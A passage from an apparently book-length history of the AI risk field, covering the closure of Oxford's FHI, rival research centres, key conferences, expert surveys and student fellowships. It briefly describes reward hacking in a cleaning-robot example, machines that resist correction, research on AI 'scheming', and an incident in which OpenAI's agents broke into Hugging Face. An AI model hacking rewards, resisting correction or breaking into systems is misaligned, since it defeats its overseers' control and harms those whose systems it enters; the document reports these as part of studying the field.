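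Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and more interest in classical philosophy. Ough assumes, without giving direct evidence, that the university designed it to replace FHI. Still, the announcement suggests that the philosophers were open to big questions about AI and objected to something about FHI in particular.

Former staff also blame FHI's management. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in someone running an institute in a political setting. She also thought much of the research was poor. The final report concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, sent messages that other departments took badly,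 and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one.

Bostrom's supporters could answer that his stubbornness also kept FHI working on AI when few academics took the danger seriously. That is a fair defence of his choice of subject, but it does not explain why an institute with 40 employees needed to fight about email software. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes, each sufficient on its own. The evidence fits that explanation better than it fits any single cause.

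### Centres that took other paths

| Centre | Founded | Home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford, philosophy | Closed by Oxford in April 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 2012 | Cambridge | Outlived FHI |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2016 | Berkeley, computer science | Outlived FHI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2017 | FHI, then independent | Left Oxford in 2021 |
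| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford, philosophy | Closed in July 2025 |

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is the closest comparison to FHI, because it was in the same faculty, had the same main donor and worked on some of the same questions. It set out to study how to do the most good in terms that philosophers and economists would recognise. Its *History of GPI* counts 20 academic workshops and lists papers in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. It also lists papers in the top economics journals, though affiliates, not staff, wrote the ones in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*.

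GPI also published criticism of ideas that were important to its supporters. David Thorstad, one of its philosophers, argued in *Ethics* that calculations showing enormous value in preventing extinction contain several mistakes. In another paper he argued against the hypothesis that AI will rapidly improve itself. A sceptical professor could read these papers and see a normal academic debate.

Oxford seems to have had less difficulty with GPI than with FHI. Open Philanthropy describes two grants to GPI worth £2.4 million, which followed earlier support in February 2023 and went partly through the university. FHI could not raise money at that time, so the donor was evidently not the obstacle. GPI also recruited an outside economist, Vivalt, as its director. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she says that she took leave from the University of Toronto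 to do the job.

Then GPI closed too, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Ough's book, published that year, had just presented it as the institute that survived the faculty's bureaucracy. GPI's own history gives no reason for the closure. The cause might have been money, the departure of key people or a decision by the university, and the lesson for other centres depends on which it was.

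Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had more eminent founders than either Oxford institute. Huw Price held a senior chair in philosophy at Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees had been president of the Royal Society, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, brought money. Ó hÉigeartaigh left FHI to become the centre's first executive director. Because Price and Rees were already important in Cambridge, the centre did not depend on a newcomer to negotiate with the university. In 2023 Cambridge grouped the centre with two others that study technology in a new institute designed for more than one discipline.

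The Center for Human-Compatible AI suited its university even better. Russell founded it in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy at the University of California, Berkeley, where he had taught computer science for thirty years. Its researchers try to design machines that remain uncertain about what people want and so have a reason to accept correction. Because this is a computer science problem, doctoral students who work on it earn computer science degrees and can apply for ordinary jobs. Russell could also recruit from his own department, whereas FHI had trouble hiring senior researchers from outside philosophy.

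Dafoe's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI, left Oxford University, which let it hire without the philosophy faculty's approval. Sandberg considers it one of the leading institutions in its field. By the time it left, it had done four years of research at Oxford and had contacts who responded to it, so its success is weak evidence that a new group could do without a university from the start.

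### Did legibility buy a longer life?

GPI published in better journals than FHI but closed after seven years, while FHI lasted nineteen. This is only one pair of institutes, and FHI had the advantage of starting when it was small and cheap and few people objected to it. Still, the comparison offers little evidence that publishing in good journals protects a centre for long.

Being easy for the university to understand probably helped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) get established. The institute was easiest to understand in its first few years, when it most needed the university to extend its stay and approve its hires. Later it had enough money and fame to ignore the faculty's standards, but it never got the legal independence that would have made this safe.

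The centres that outlived FHI had founders with secure positions inside the university, and the founder of the Berkeley centre also belonged to the discipline whose work the centre was meant to change. Frickel and Gross would expect both to help. Advocates who want to found a centre but lack such a position could look for an insider to run it, though the insider might take it in a different direction.

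FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford but stayed because they valued the university's name. By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues were working at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the arrival of superintelligent machines. Its office is in Oxford, but it has no connection with the university.

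## Entering a discipline's own conferences and journals

FHI gave philosophers a place to study AI risk, but only computer scientists could change how people build AI. Computer scientists present their best work at a few large annual conferences, which review and publish papers much as journals do in other subjects. Until about 2015, people worried about AI risk mostly spoke at meetings they had organised themselves, such as the Singularity Summit and the Oxford conferences. To reach the rest of the field, they needed its reviewers to accept AI risk as a computer science topic.

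### The AAAI panel

The field's main scholarly society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had already considered the matter once. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel of leading researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI wrote that the panel would address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". One group discussed long-term dangers, another nearer-term problems such as privacy and malicious software, and a third ethics and law.

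The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they chose the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also to allude to the biologists' 1975 meeting there. They thought the resemblance was slight, because the biologists had stopped their own experiments after a sudden advance, while AI researchers were openly somewhat disappointed by their field's pace.

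The panellists were sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and of any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term dangers suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes". Gieryn would probably call this boundary work, since the interim report traced such fears to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. The report mentioned a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" but did not state it.

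Still, the panel gave the subject a small place in the discipline. It recommended more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. In July 2009 panellists presented the findings at a major AI conference in Pasadena, according to its programme (IJCAI, *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, 2009). Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, named the panel as the origin of a long-running Stanford project on AI's effects on society.

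### Puerto Rico

Six years later, Horvitz and Selman helped to organise a meeting with a very different result. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tegmark, Tallinn and others had founded in 2014, invited AI researchers, economists, lawyers and people who worked on existential risk to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. No journalists attended, and nobody could repeat a remark without the speaker's permission, so professors could express or ridicule a worry without being quoted in a newspaper.

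The Puerto Rico conference had no university host and drew its standing from an eleven-member scientific committee, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The committee included Russell and Norvig, who had written the standard textbook, as well as three founders of DeepMind and the president of the organisation behind the Pasadena conference. Tegmark was the only FLI founder on the committee, and no member came from FHI or MIRI. Funding came from Tallinn, FLI and the Cambridge centre that Tallinn had co-founded.

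The programme's order resembled that of Foresight's 1989 conference. Sessions on economics and on ways of creating human-level AI came before one called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" late on the second full day. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel. The organisers left more than two hours free each afternoon for conversation on the beach.

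Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its executive director later that year, had expected to spend the weekend answering objections. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he described "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and called the conference the turning point for his subject.

Selman gave a different reason for the change. In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the meeting, he recalled that the warnings in 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He said many researchers had since changed their minds because machines were at last learning to see and hear. He described Stanley, the car that Thrun had shown at the 2006 Singularity Summit, as driving around "blind". By 2015, neural networks could recognise images and speech, so researchers could connect them to decades of earlier work on planning and reasoning.

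Selman's explanation for why opinions changed is more convincing. The AAAI panel had brought some of the same people to another pleasant seaside venue in 2009, and they had agreed that there was little to fear. The Puerto Rico meeting probably let researchers discover that their colleagues had also become concerned, and agree on a response.

### A mild letter and a large donation

The participants produced an open letter and a longer list of research priorities. The letter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says that AI could bring huge benefits and recommends research on "avoiding potential pitfalls". Its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence, and it cites the sceptical AAAI panel as a precedent.

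At least six members of that panel signed the letter, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed too. AAAI's magazine printed the letter, which had nearly 7,000 signatures by press time, according to an editor's note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

Such a letter is easy to sign and easy to overinterpret. LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human survival, and signing the letter did not commit him to that idea. But the signatures impressed Musk, who gave FLI $10 million for research. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important."

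FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37 teams to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.186 million of that and saw the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. The winners included AAAI's president, Thomas Dietterich, and one of its past presidents. Dietterich proposed to study how an AI system could recognise situations its designers had not anticipated. He could do that without holding any view on superintelligence, though the same programme also funded MIRI to study superintelligence directly.

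FLI capped the share of its grants that universities could take for overheads at 15 per cent and told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought these terms might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, and might partly explain why few projects involved deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Deep learning had driven the progress that worried Selman's colleagues, and it later became the basis of almost all leading AI systems.

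### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a second conference, at Asilomar. The organisers had condensed existing proposals for managing AI into a list of principles and asked guests to suggest changes before the meeting. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and everybody voted on each version. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that 23 principles each won the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

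A threshold that high favours wording that hardly anyone can reject. One principle advises against assuming a particular upper limit on AI's abilities, since experts disagree about this. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed because he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon, and he called that worry "a distraction" from problems such as job losses. FLI could count him as a supporter even though he rejected what he took to be the principle's point. When the biologists returned to Asilomar in 2025, their entreaties needed only 10 per cent support, so they could include proposals that most participants had not endorsed.

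### Turning a warning into research problems

A conference reviewer needs a defined problem and a way to tell whether a solution works, and neither the letter nor the principles provided either. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was the most influential attempt to provide both. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

Several of them knew the risk movement well and had doubts about it. In *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, an Open Philanthropy transcript from October 2013, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky tells Yudkowsky that he, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt often complain to one another about MIRI's choices. Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, another co-author, had been in Puerto Rico. Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess applications for the Musk grants, one of which supported Christiano.

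They kept their distance from the movement in print. They cited Bostrom's book and then wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". They discussed FHI and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community" and said that MIRI's work was more philosophical than theirs. An accident, in their sense, happens when a system produces harmful results that its designer did not intend. The designer may have specified the wrong goal, or may be unable to check the right one often enough, or the system may go wrong while learning. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans offices:

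| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, since nobody can check every item |
| Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory in ways that are safe only in an office |

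Suppose a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box, and a vase is in the way. A penalty for breaking vases would not protect everything else in the room, so the designer might penalise change in general. The penalty could grow with the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But then the robot would also try to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing. That works badly if the robot is holding something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, since a spinning fan could count as constant or as always changing.

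A reviewer can check each of these steps, and a student can program and test a simple version. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues suggested training a speech recogniser on standard recordings and testing whether its confidence scores reflect its accuracy on noisy or accented speech.

The translation left out the movement's main fear, which was of a machine capable enough to resist correction. A cleaning robot is not that capable. Amodei and colleagues expected their problems to become more important as AI improved, but they could not show that solutions for weak systems would work on strong ones. One of them, Christiano, said in September 2026 that he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

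In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) criticised the original list of problems for neglecting people and organisations. They compared three of the problems with real failures, including a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. The car's software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but Uber's managers had also rarely used their means of monitoring whether test drivers were paying attention. Federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe concluded that engineers who study only a designer's intentions will miss such organisational causes. They are right about the crash, though better recognition software might also have prevented it.

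Even so, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used the list to introduce the subject, but noted that later researchers had widened the definition of safety to include monitoring and effects on society.

### Workshops and tracks

Conferences began to include the subject in 2015. According to MIRI, AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics that year, and two other major conferences planned sessions. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* reports that the institute also ran a booth at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where its representative spoke to hundreds of researchers.

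A workshop is the easiest part of a conference to enter. Its organisers choose their own reviewers and speakers, and the papers often stay out of the official proceedings. Speakers can still mention the conference's name, although its main committee has not judged their work. A track is harder to get because the conference itself recruits the reviewers. Accepted papers are published alongside the conference's other papers.

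AAAI first hosted work on AI ethics and safety outside its main conference programme, then brought safety work into it. In 2018 it started a separate annual conference on AI, ethics and society with another scholarly association, and from 2019 a series of safety workshops ran alongside its main meeting. The main meeting had a special track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one in 2025 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A special track gives authors reviewers who know the subject, but it may also shield their papers from sceptics in the general reviewer pool.

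### Surveys of people at conferences

Movements can also survey people at meetings and quote the results, which depend heavily on the meeting. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 100 of 123 respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. At a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, 21 respondents gave even odds that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2040.

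Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, collected these earlier results and tried to improve on them. In 2012 and 2013 they used a questionnaire to ask four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and how good or bad the long-run effect on humanity would be.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Mean probability of "existential catastrophe" |
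|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Participants in the December 2012 Oxford conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The two conference groups received 36 per cent of the invitations but gave 68 per cent of the answers, so the overall figure of 18 per cent mostly reflects their opinion. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered the average to about 12 per cent, and leaving out the conference groups would have lowered it to about 7 per cent.

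Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between theoretical and technical researchers, but they also say that the vast majority of participants in the general AI conferences did technical work. The groups with the higher estimates had also attended meetings organised or hosted by the people asking the questions, and the Oxford group had just been offered a conference on the risks. The 2011 participants weren't necessarily believers, since many of them doubted that AI would progress easily. The groups' estimated dates varied less, with the median year for a 50 per cent chance of such machines falling between 2040 and 2050.

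Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents by personal email to find out whether they shared his view. Only three answered, far too few to tell.

The survey results went into *Superintelligence*, and Müller and Bostrom thought they were reason enough to study the risks. Others found surveys reassuring. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) used them to explain that human-level AI was "decades away at least", which left time to prepare.

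### Surveys of conference authors

Later surveys sampled people who had published at the leading conferences. The conferences' reviewers had in effect chosen the sample, so the surveyors could not select their own friends. Katja Grace, whom the 2015 letter lists as a MIRI researcher, led these surveys through a project called AI Impacts.

| Year | Conferences and journals sampled | Replies | Response rate | Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction |
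|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |

The median of 5 per cent is not directly comparable with Müller and Bostrom's mean of 18 per cent, because a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot. For example, a separate 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. Low response rates are another problem, because researchers who think about the risks or are enthusiastic about AI's prospects may be more likely to answer.

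The wording of the questions also affects the results. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points to a much larger effect on dates. The median estimate moved by more than 69 years when the survey asked about the "full automation of labor" instead of machines that could do most jobs as well as people.

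Advocates tend to leave out these details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal by MIRI researchers, cites the 38 per cent in support of "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. The paper fairly uses the lowest of the available figures, but that figure also means that 62 per cent of respondents put the chance below one in ten. The survey does not show broad agreement that the risk of extinction is larger than 5 per cent, though a person might reasonably want action against a risk of that size.

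People who attend an event about AI risk still give much higher estimates than conference authors. Before a public discussion at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was around 50 per cent, about ten times the researchers' median, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent.

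Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in a more recent policy survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This result is not an update of the 5 per cent figure, because people can want a slower pace for many reasons, including job losses and misuse.

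### New institutions and new limits

The subject now has its own scholarly society, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, with Russell as its president. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and another at UNESCO's headquarters there a year later. Its name combines the concerns of two groups of researchers who had often competed for attention, those worried about losing control of AI and those worried about harms such as discrimination.

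Governments have also commissioned summaries of the research. After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Bengio led an international scientific report on AI safety, which was first published in full in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. In 2009 AAAI's panel had attributed concern about loss of control to futurists and novelists, but these reports treat it as one risk among several and describe the evidence and the disagreements.

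Meanwhile, publishing an argument quickly has become harder. Most computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a website for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results, so it suits people who want to warn about something that has not happened. Some conferences review such papers, and ICML has had a track for them since 2024.

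A year later, in an announcement called "Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI", arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. It described the cap as a stopgap after AI had helped double submissions in two years.

"Concrete Problems" might not get past the first rule today. It reviews earlier work and proposes experiments without reporting any, so a moderator could easily class it as a review or a position paper. It did more than any other paper to make AI risk acceptable to reviewers, but Amodei and colleagues posted it on arXiv and never published it at a conference or in a journal, so it did not have to pass peer review.

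### Staying outside the academy

Many researchers who work on AI risk have not tried to enter the discipline's venues. They work at companies or non-profits and publish on their own websites or on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. Some also use the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot where existing members must trust newcomers before letting them join. Its moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

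*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, gives the arguments on both sides. Transformer covers AI, and its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funds much of AI safety research, so the publication is not a hostile outsider.

The main argument for staying outside academic venues is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that the most advanced AI changes as much in that time as other fields do in three years. On LessWrong, an author can get detailed criticism within a day. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years has little reason to spend a year on revisions. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, added that most machine-learning researchers see the important papers on social media before a conference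 begins. Academic reviewing is also unreliable, since overworked reviewers sometimes have a chatbot do it for them.

Critics reply that too few kinds of people are doing the criticizing. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' suspicion of the field to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer also quotes researchers who likened studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, to the ape-language research of the 1970s. Scientists who hoped chimpanzees could learn sign language had read too much into their gestures. The AI researchers feared that a close-knit group expecting dangerous AI could make the same mistake. They still took scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

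David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual venues. They tended to give three reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. The first reason describes something close to insularity, and only the third has much to do with speed.

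A team that skips journals can still seek outside criticism by posting a preprint and sending it to a sceptical specialist on the day it finishes. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety don't engage with the existing literature and so reinvent published methods. If the complaint is right, these newcomers are losing some of the time they hoped to save.

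## Who joined and who stayed away

A student can now go from a first meeting about AI risk to a paid research job without taking a university course on the subject. Student groups, reading courses and private fellowships provide much of the training. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) examines how these arrangements create and maintain a field. It describes the field's members as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge.

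They open with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and online forums, takes a job building language models, and reads the forums' papers on making those models safer in their spare time. The student only then notices how much one community has influenced these choices.

### The closed-community argument

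The qualitative research covered four activities, according to a talk summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed and several colleagues worked. Web forums and career advisers give newcomers company and point them to jobs. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive suggest how urgent the work is. Research papers turn shared worries into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on questions the organisers choose.

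Ahmed and colleagues argued that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that powerful AI is close makes a career change look urgent, and people who change careers may write the next papers and forecasts. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them.

This is plausible, but much of it would also fit economics, where professors train their successors and award one another prizes. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other groups concerned about AI in depth, so readers can't tell from the article whether AI safety is unusually closed. Their point about mixing moral conviction with factual claims is harder to dismiss, because someone who has changed careers because of a forecast has a reason to keep believing it.

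People in the field concede some of this. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Krueger has warned other LessWrong users that some established academics take them for overconfident beginners. However, interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, reported in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), suggest that the field is more divided than an outsider might infer. Some of the experts named insularity as one of the field's mistakes.

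### From student group to job

In spring 2022, the organisers of Stanford's effective altruism group split off a new group for AI alignment. Mukobi explained in *The Tree of Life* that effective altruism might put off some students who would be good at alignment research. Some members of the original group had also complained that it seemed to be only about AI.

Under the plan, organisers would use mass emails and lecture announcements to invite students to a session with free food and books. Interested students would join a reading group, usually following an existing online course. The organisers would then make the most promising students "Core Members" and help them find work through individual meetings, weekly study sessions and introductions to professionals. Mukobi estimated that one organiser working ten hours a week could look after 16 readers and 5 core members.

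Mukobi used the word "alignment" partly to distinguish the group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, an established research group. But the organisers also hoped to attach themselves to that centre, or to Stanford's initiative on existential risk, to "inherit some of their reputations and connections". The student club was trying to gain credibility by association, much as Foresight had in 1989. By June 2023 the club, Stanford AI Alignment, had departed from parts of the plan, but it still describes its mission as moving students into "highly-impactful careers in AI safety".

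Other groups run similar courses, often called fellowships. Georgia Tech's group enrolls more than 70 students in its course each semester and published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years. Harvard's group expects participants to know the basics of machine learning before they start, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. The group directs people interested in policy to a separate course.

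Most leading American universities still have no such group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which began looking for student founders in 2026, counted groups at 37 of the top 100. In a 2023 survey it cites, people working on catastrophic risks named university groups more often than any other influence on their careers. One obstacle to starting a group is that the founder has to become "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone.

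After a reading course, a student can try research under supervision. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that supports student groups, runs SPAR, which pairs beginners with mentors. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Many applicants said recent events, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, had prompted their interest. An alarming incident may attract people faster than years of conferences, although Kairos also noticed more weak applications.

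MATS, a full-time fellowship in Berkeley and London, is harder to get into. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026. Language models did much of the screening in the first two stages, which left 804 applicants. Mentors reviewed those 804, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent of all applicants.

For experimental research, the largest track, MATS combined three scores:

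composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

It also multiplied the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it was distant. If each score runs from 0 to 1, a perfect candidate from a distant field would get 0.80 instead of 1. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it disadvantages people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including researchers without machine-learning experience. MATS said in its next call for applications that it wanted such people.

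The next step is to publish a paper. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and of the 106 respondents it could match to recent cohorts, about 68 had published something since the programme and 35 had a paper at a top conference. The true rates are probably lower, since successful alumni were more likely to answer. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A fellowship evidently gives newcomers credibility they can use before they have much of a record, as Munich's prestige did for Dietrich in Latour and Woolgar's study.

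Some fellowships also lead to a job with the host. Anthropic reports that more than 35 per cent of its past fellows stayed to work on safety full time.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has run a part-time biosecurity fellowship since 2012 for people who already have careers in fields such as medicine, public health, the military and law. Fellows keep their jobs, attend workshops together and meet senior officials. MATS mostly produces new specialists who then need employers, whereas the Johns Hopkins fellows can bring an interest in biosecurity to the employers they already have. Frickel and Gross's emphasis on secure posts favours the Johns Hopkins approach, although that approach depends on finding professionals whose existing work is relevant. MATS added its own biosecurity track in autumn 2026.

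### How many people work in the field?

In September 2025, organisations focused on AI safety had roughly 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The comparable estimate for 2022 was 400. These numbers come largely from organisations' websites and depend on which organisations were counted. They miss academics who study safety in ordinary departments, and probably many Chinese researchers. They also include 25 people at a Cambridge centre where perhaps only a quarter of the staff work on the risks of advanced AI.

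In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which implies a few hundred.

Research fellowship organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, about twice the entire 2025 workforce. Some people complete more than one fellowship, but many will still have to find work outside the field. Employers are also short of experienced researchers to supervise new recruits.

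Claims about where graduates go depend on what counts as AI safety work. MATS reported, after 446 people had gone through the programme, that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS also let people say they worked on AI capabilities, meaning making systems more powerful, and three did. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the main training of its models, and another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Someone else with the same job might have answered that they worked on safety.

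*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tracked more than 600 alumni of several fellowships through their LinkedIn profiles, and relied on AI tools and the compiler's judgment to decide who worked in the field. Kairos counted around 80 former participants in full-time roles. An AI agent searched for them, and staff then checked that each worked at what they considered a "mission-aligned organization", so a person who does the same research for an employer with other aims may not be counted.

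### Researchers who study present harms

Researchers in AI ethics study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who prepare training data. They already had academic venues, chiefly AAAI's conference on AI, ethics and society and a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from these two conferences to represent AI ethics. They found no peer-reviewed conference exclusively for AI safety, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and the websites of laboratories and researchers.

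Many ethics researchers also had reasons not to join the other side. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the main one the distraction argument. According to this argument, concentrating on an unlikely future catastrophe takes limited money, talent and public attention away from people whom AI is already harming, many of them in marginalised groups, and makes them wait for justice until a speculative danger has been dealt with.

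This tension intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter cited a well-known paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of language models. Four of the paper's authors responded that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored harm companies were already causing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) think that media coverage, open letters and social media posts made an older tension more visible, and that the perceived conflict still affects how people frame debates about AI.

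Critics also object to how advocates of AI safety explain the danger. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) want researchers to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how people build AI into institutions. They argue that any future AI catastrophe would have to arise from those institutional arrangements.

Safety researchers answer the distraction argument by saying that if future systems could escape human control, rules written only for today's systems would not be enough, and waiting for proof could be fatal. They also make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that ethics researchers often recommend "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling an engineer what to change in a model. This is a fair complaint about some papers, but engineers can't fix everything. For example, a recommendation that a police force stop using a system may be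 clear and require no change to the model.

The distraction argument depends on the two groups competing for the same money and attention. They sometimes do, for example when a minister has only one afternoon to spend on AI. But a donor who wants to prevent extinction might otherwise have given to asteroid research rather than to research on biased hiring software.

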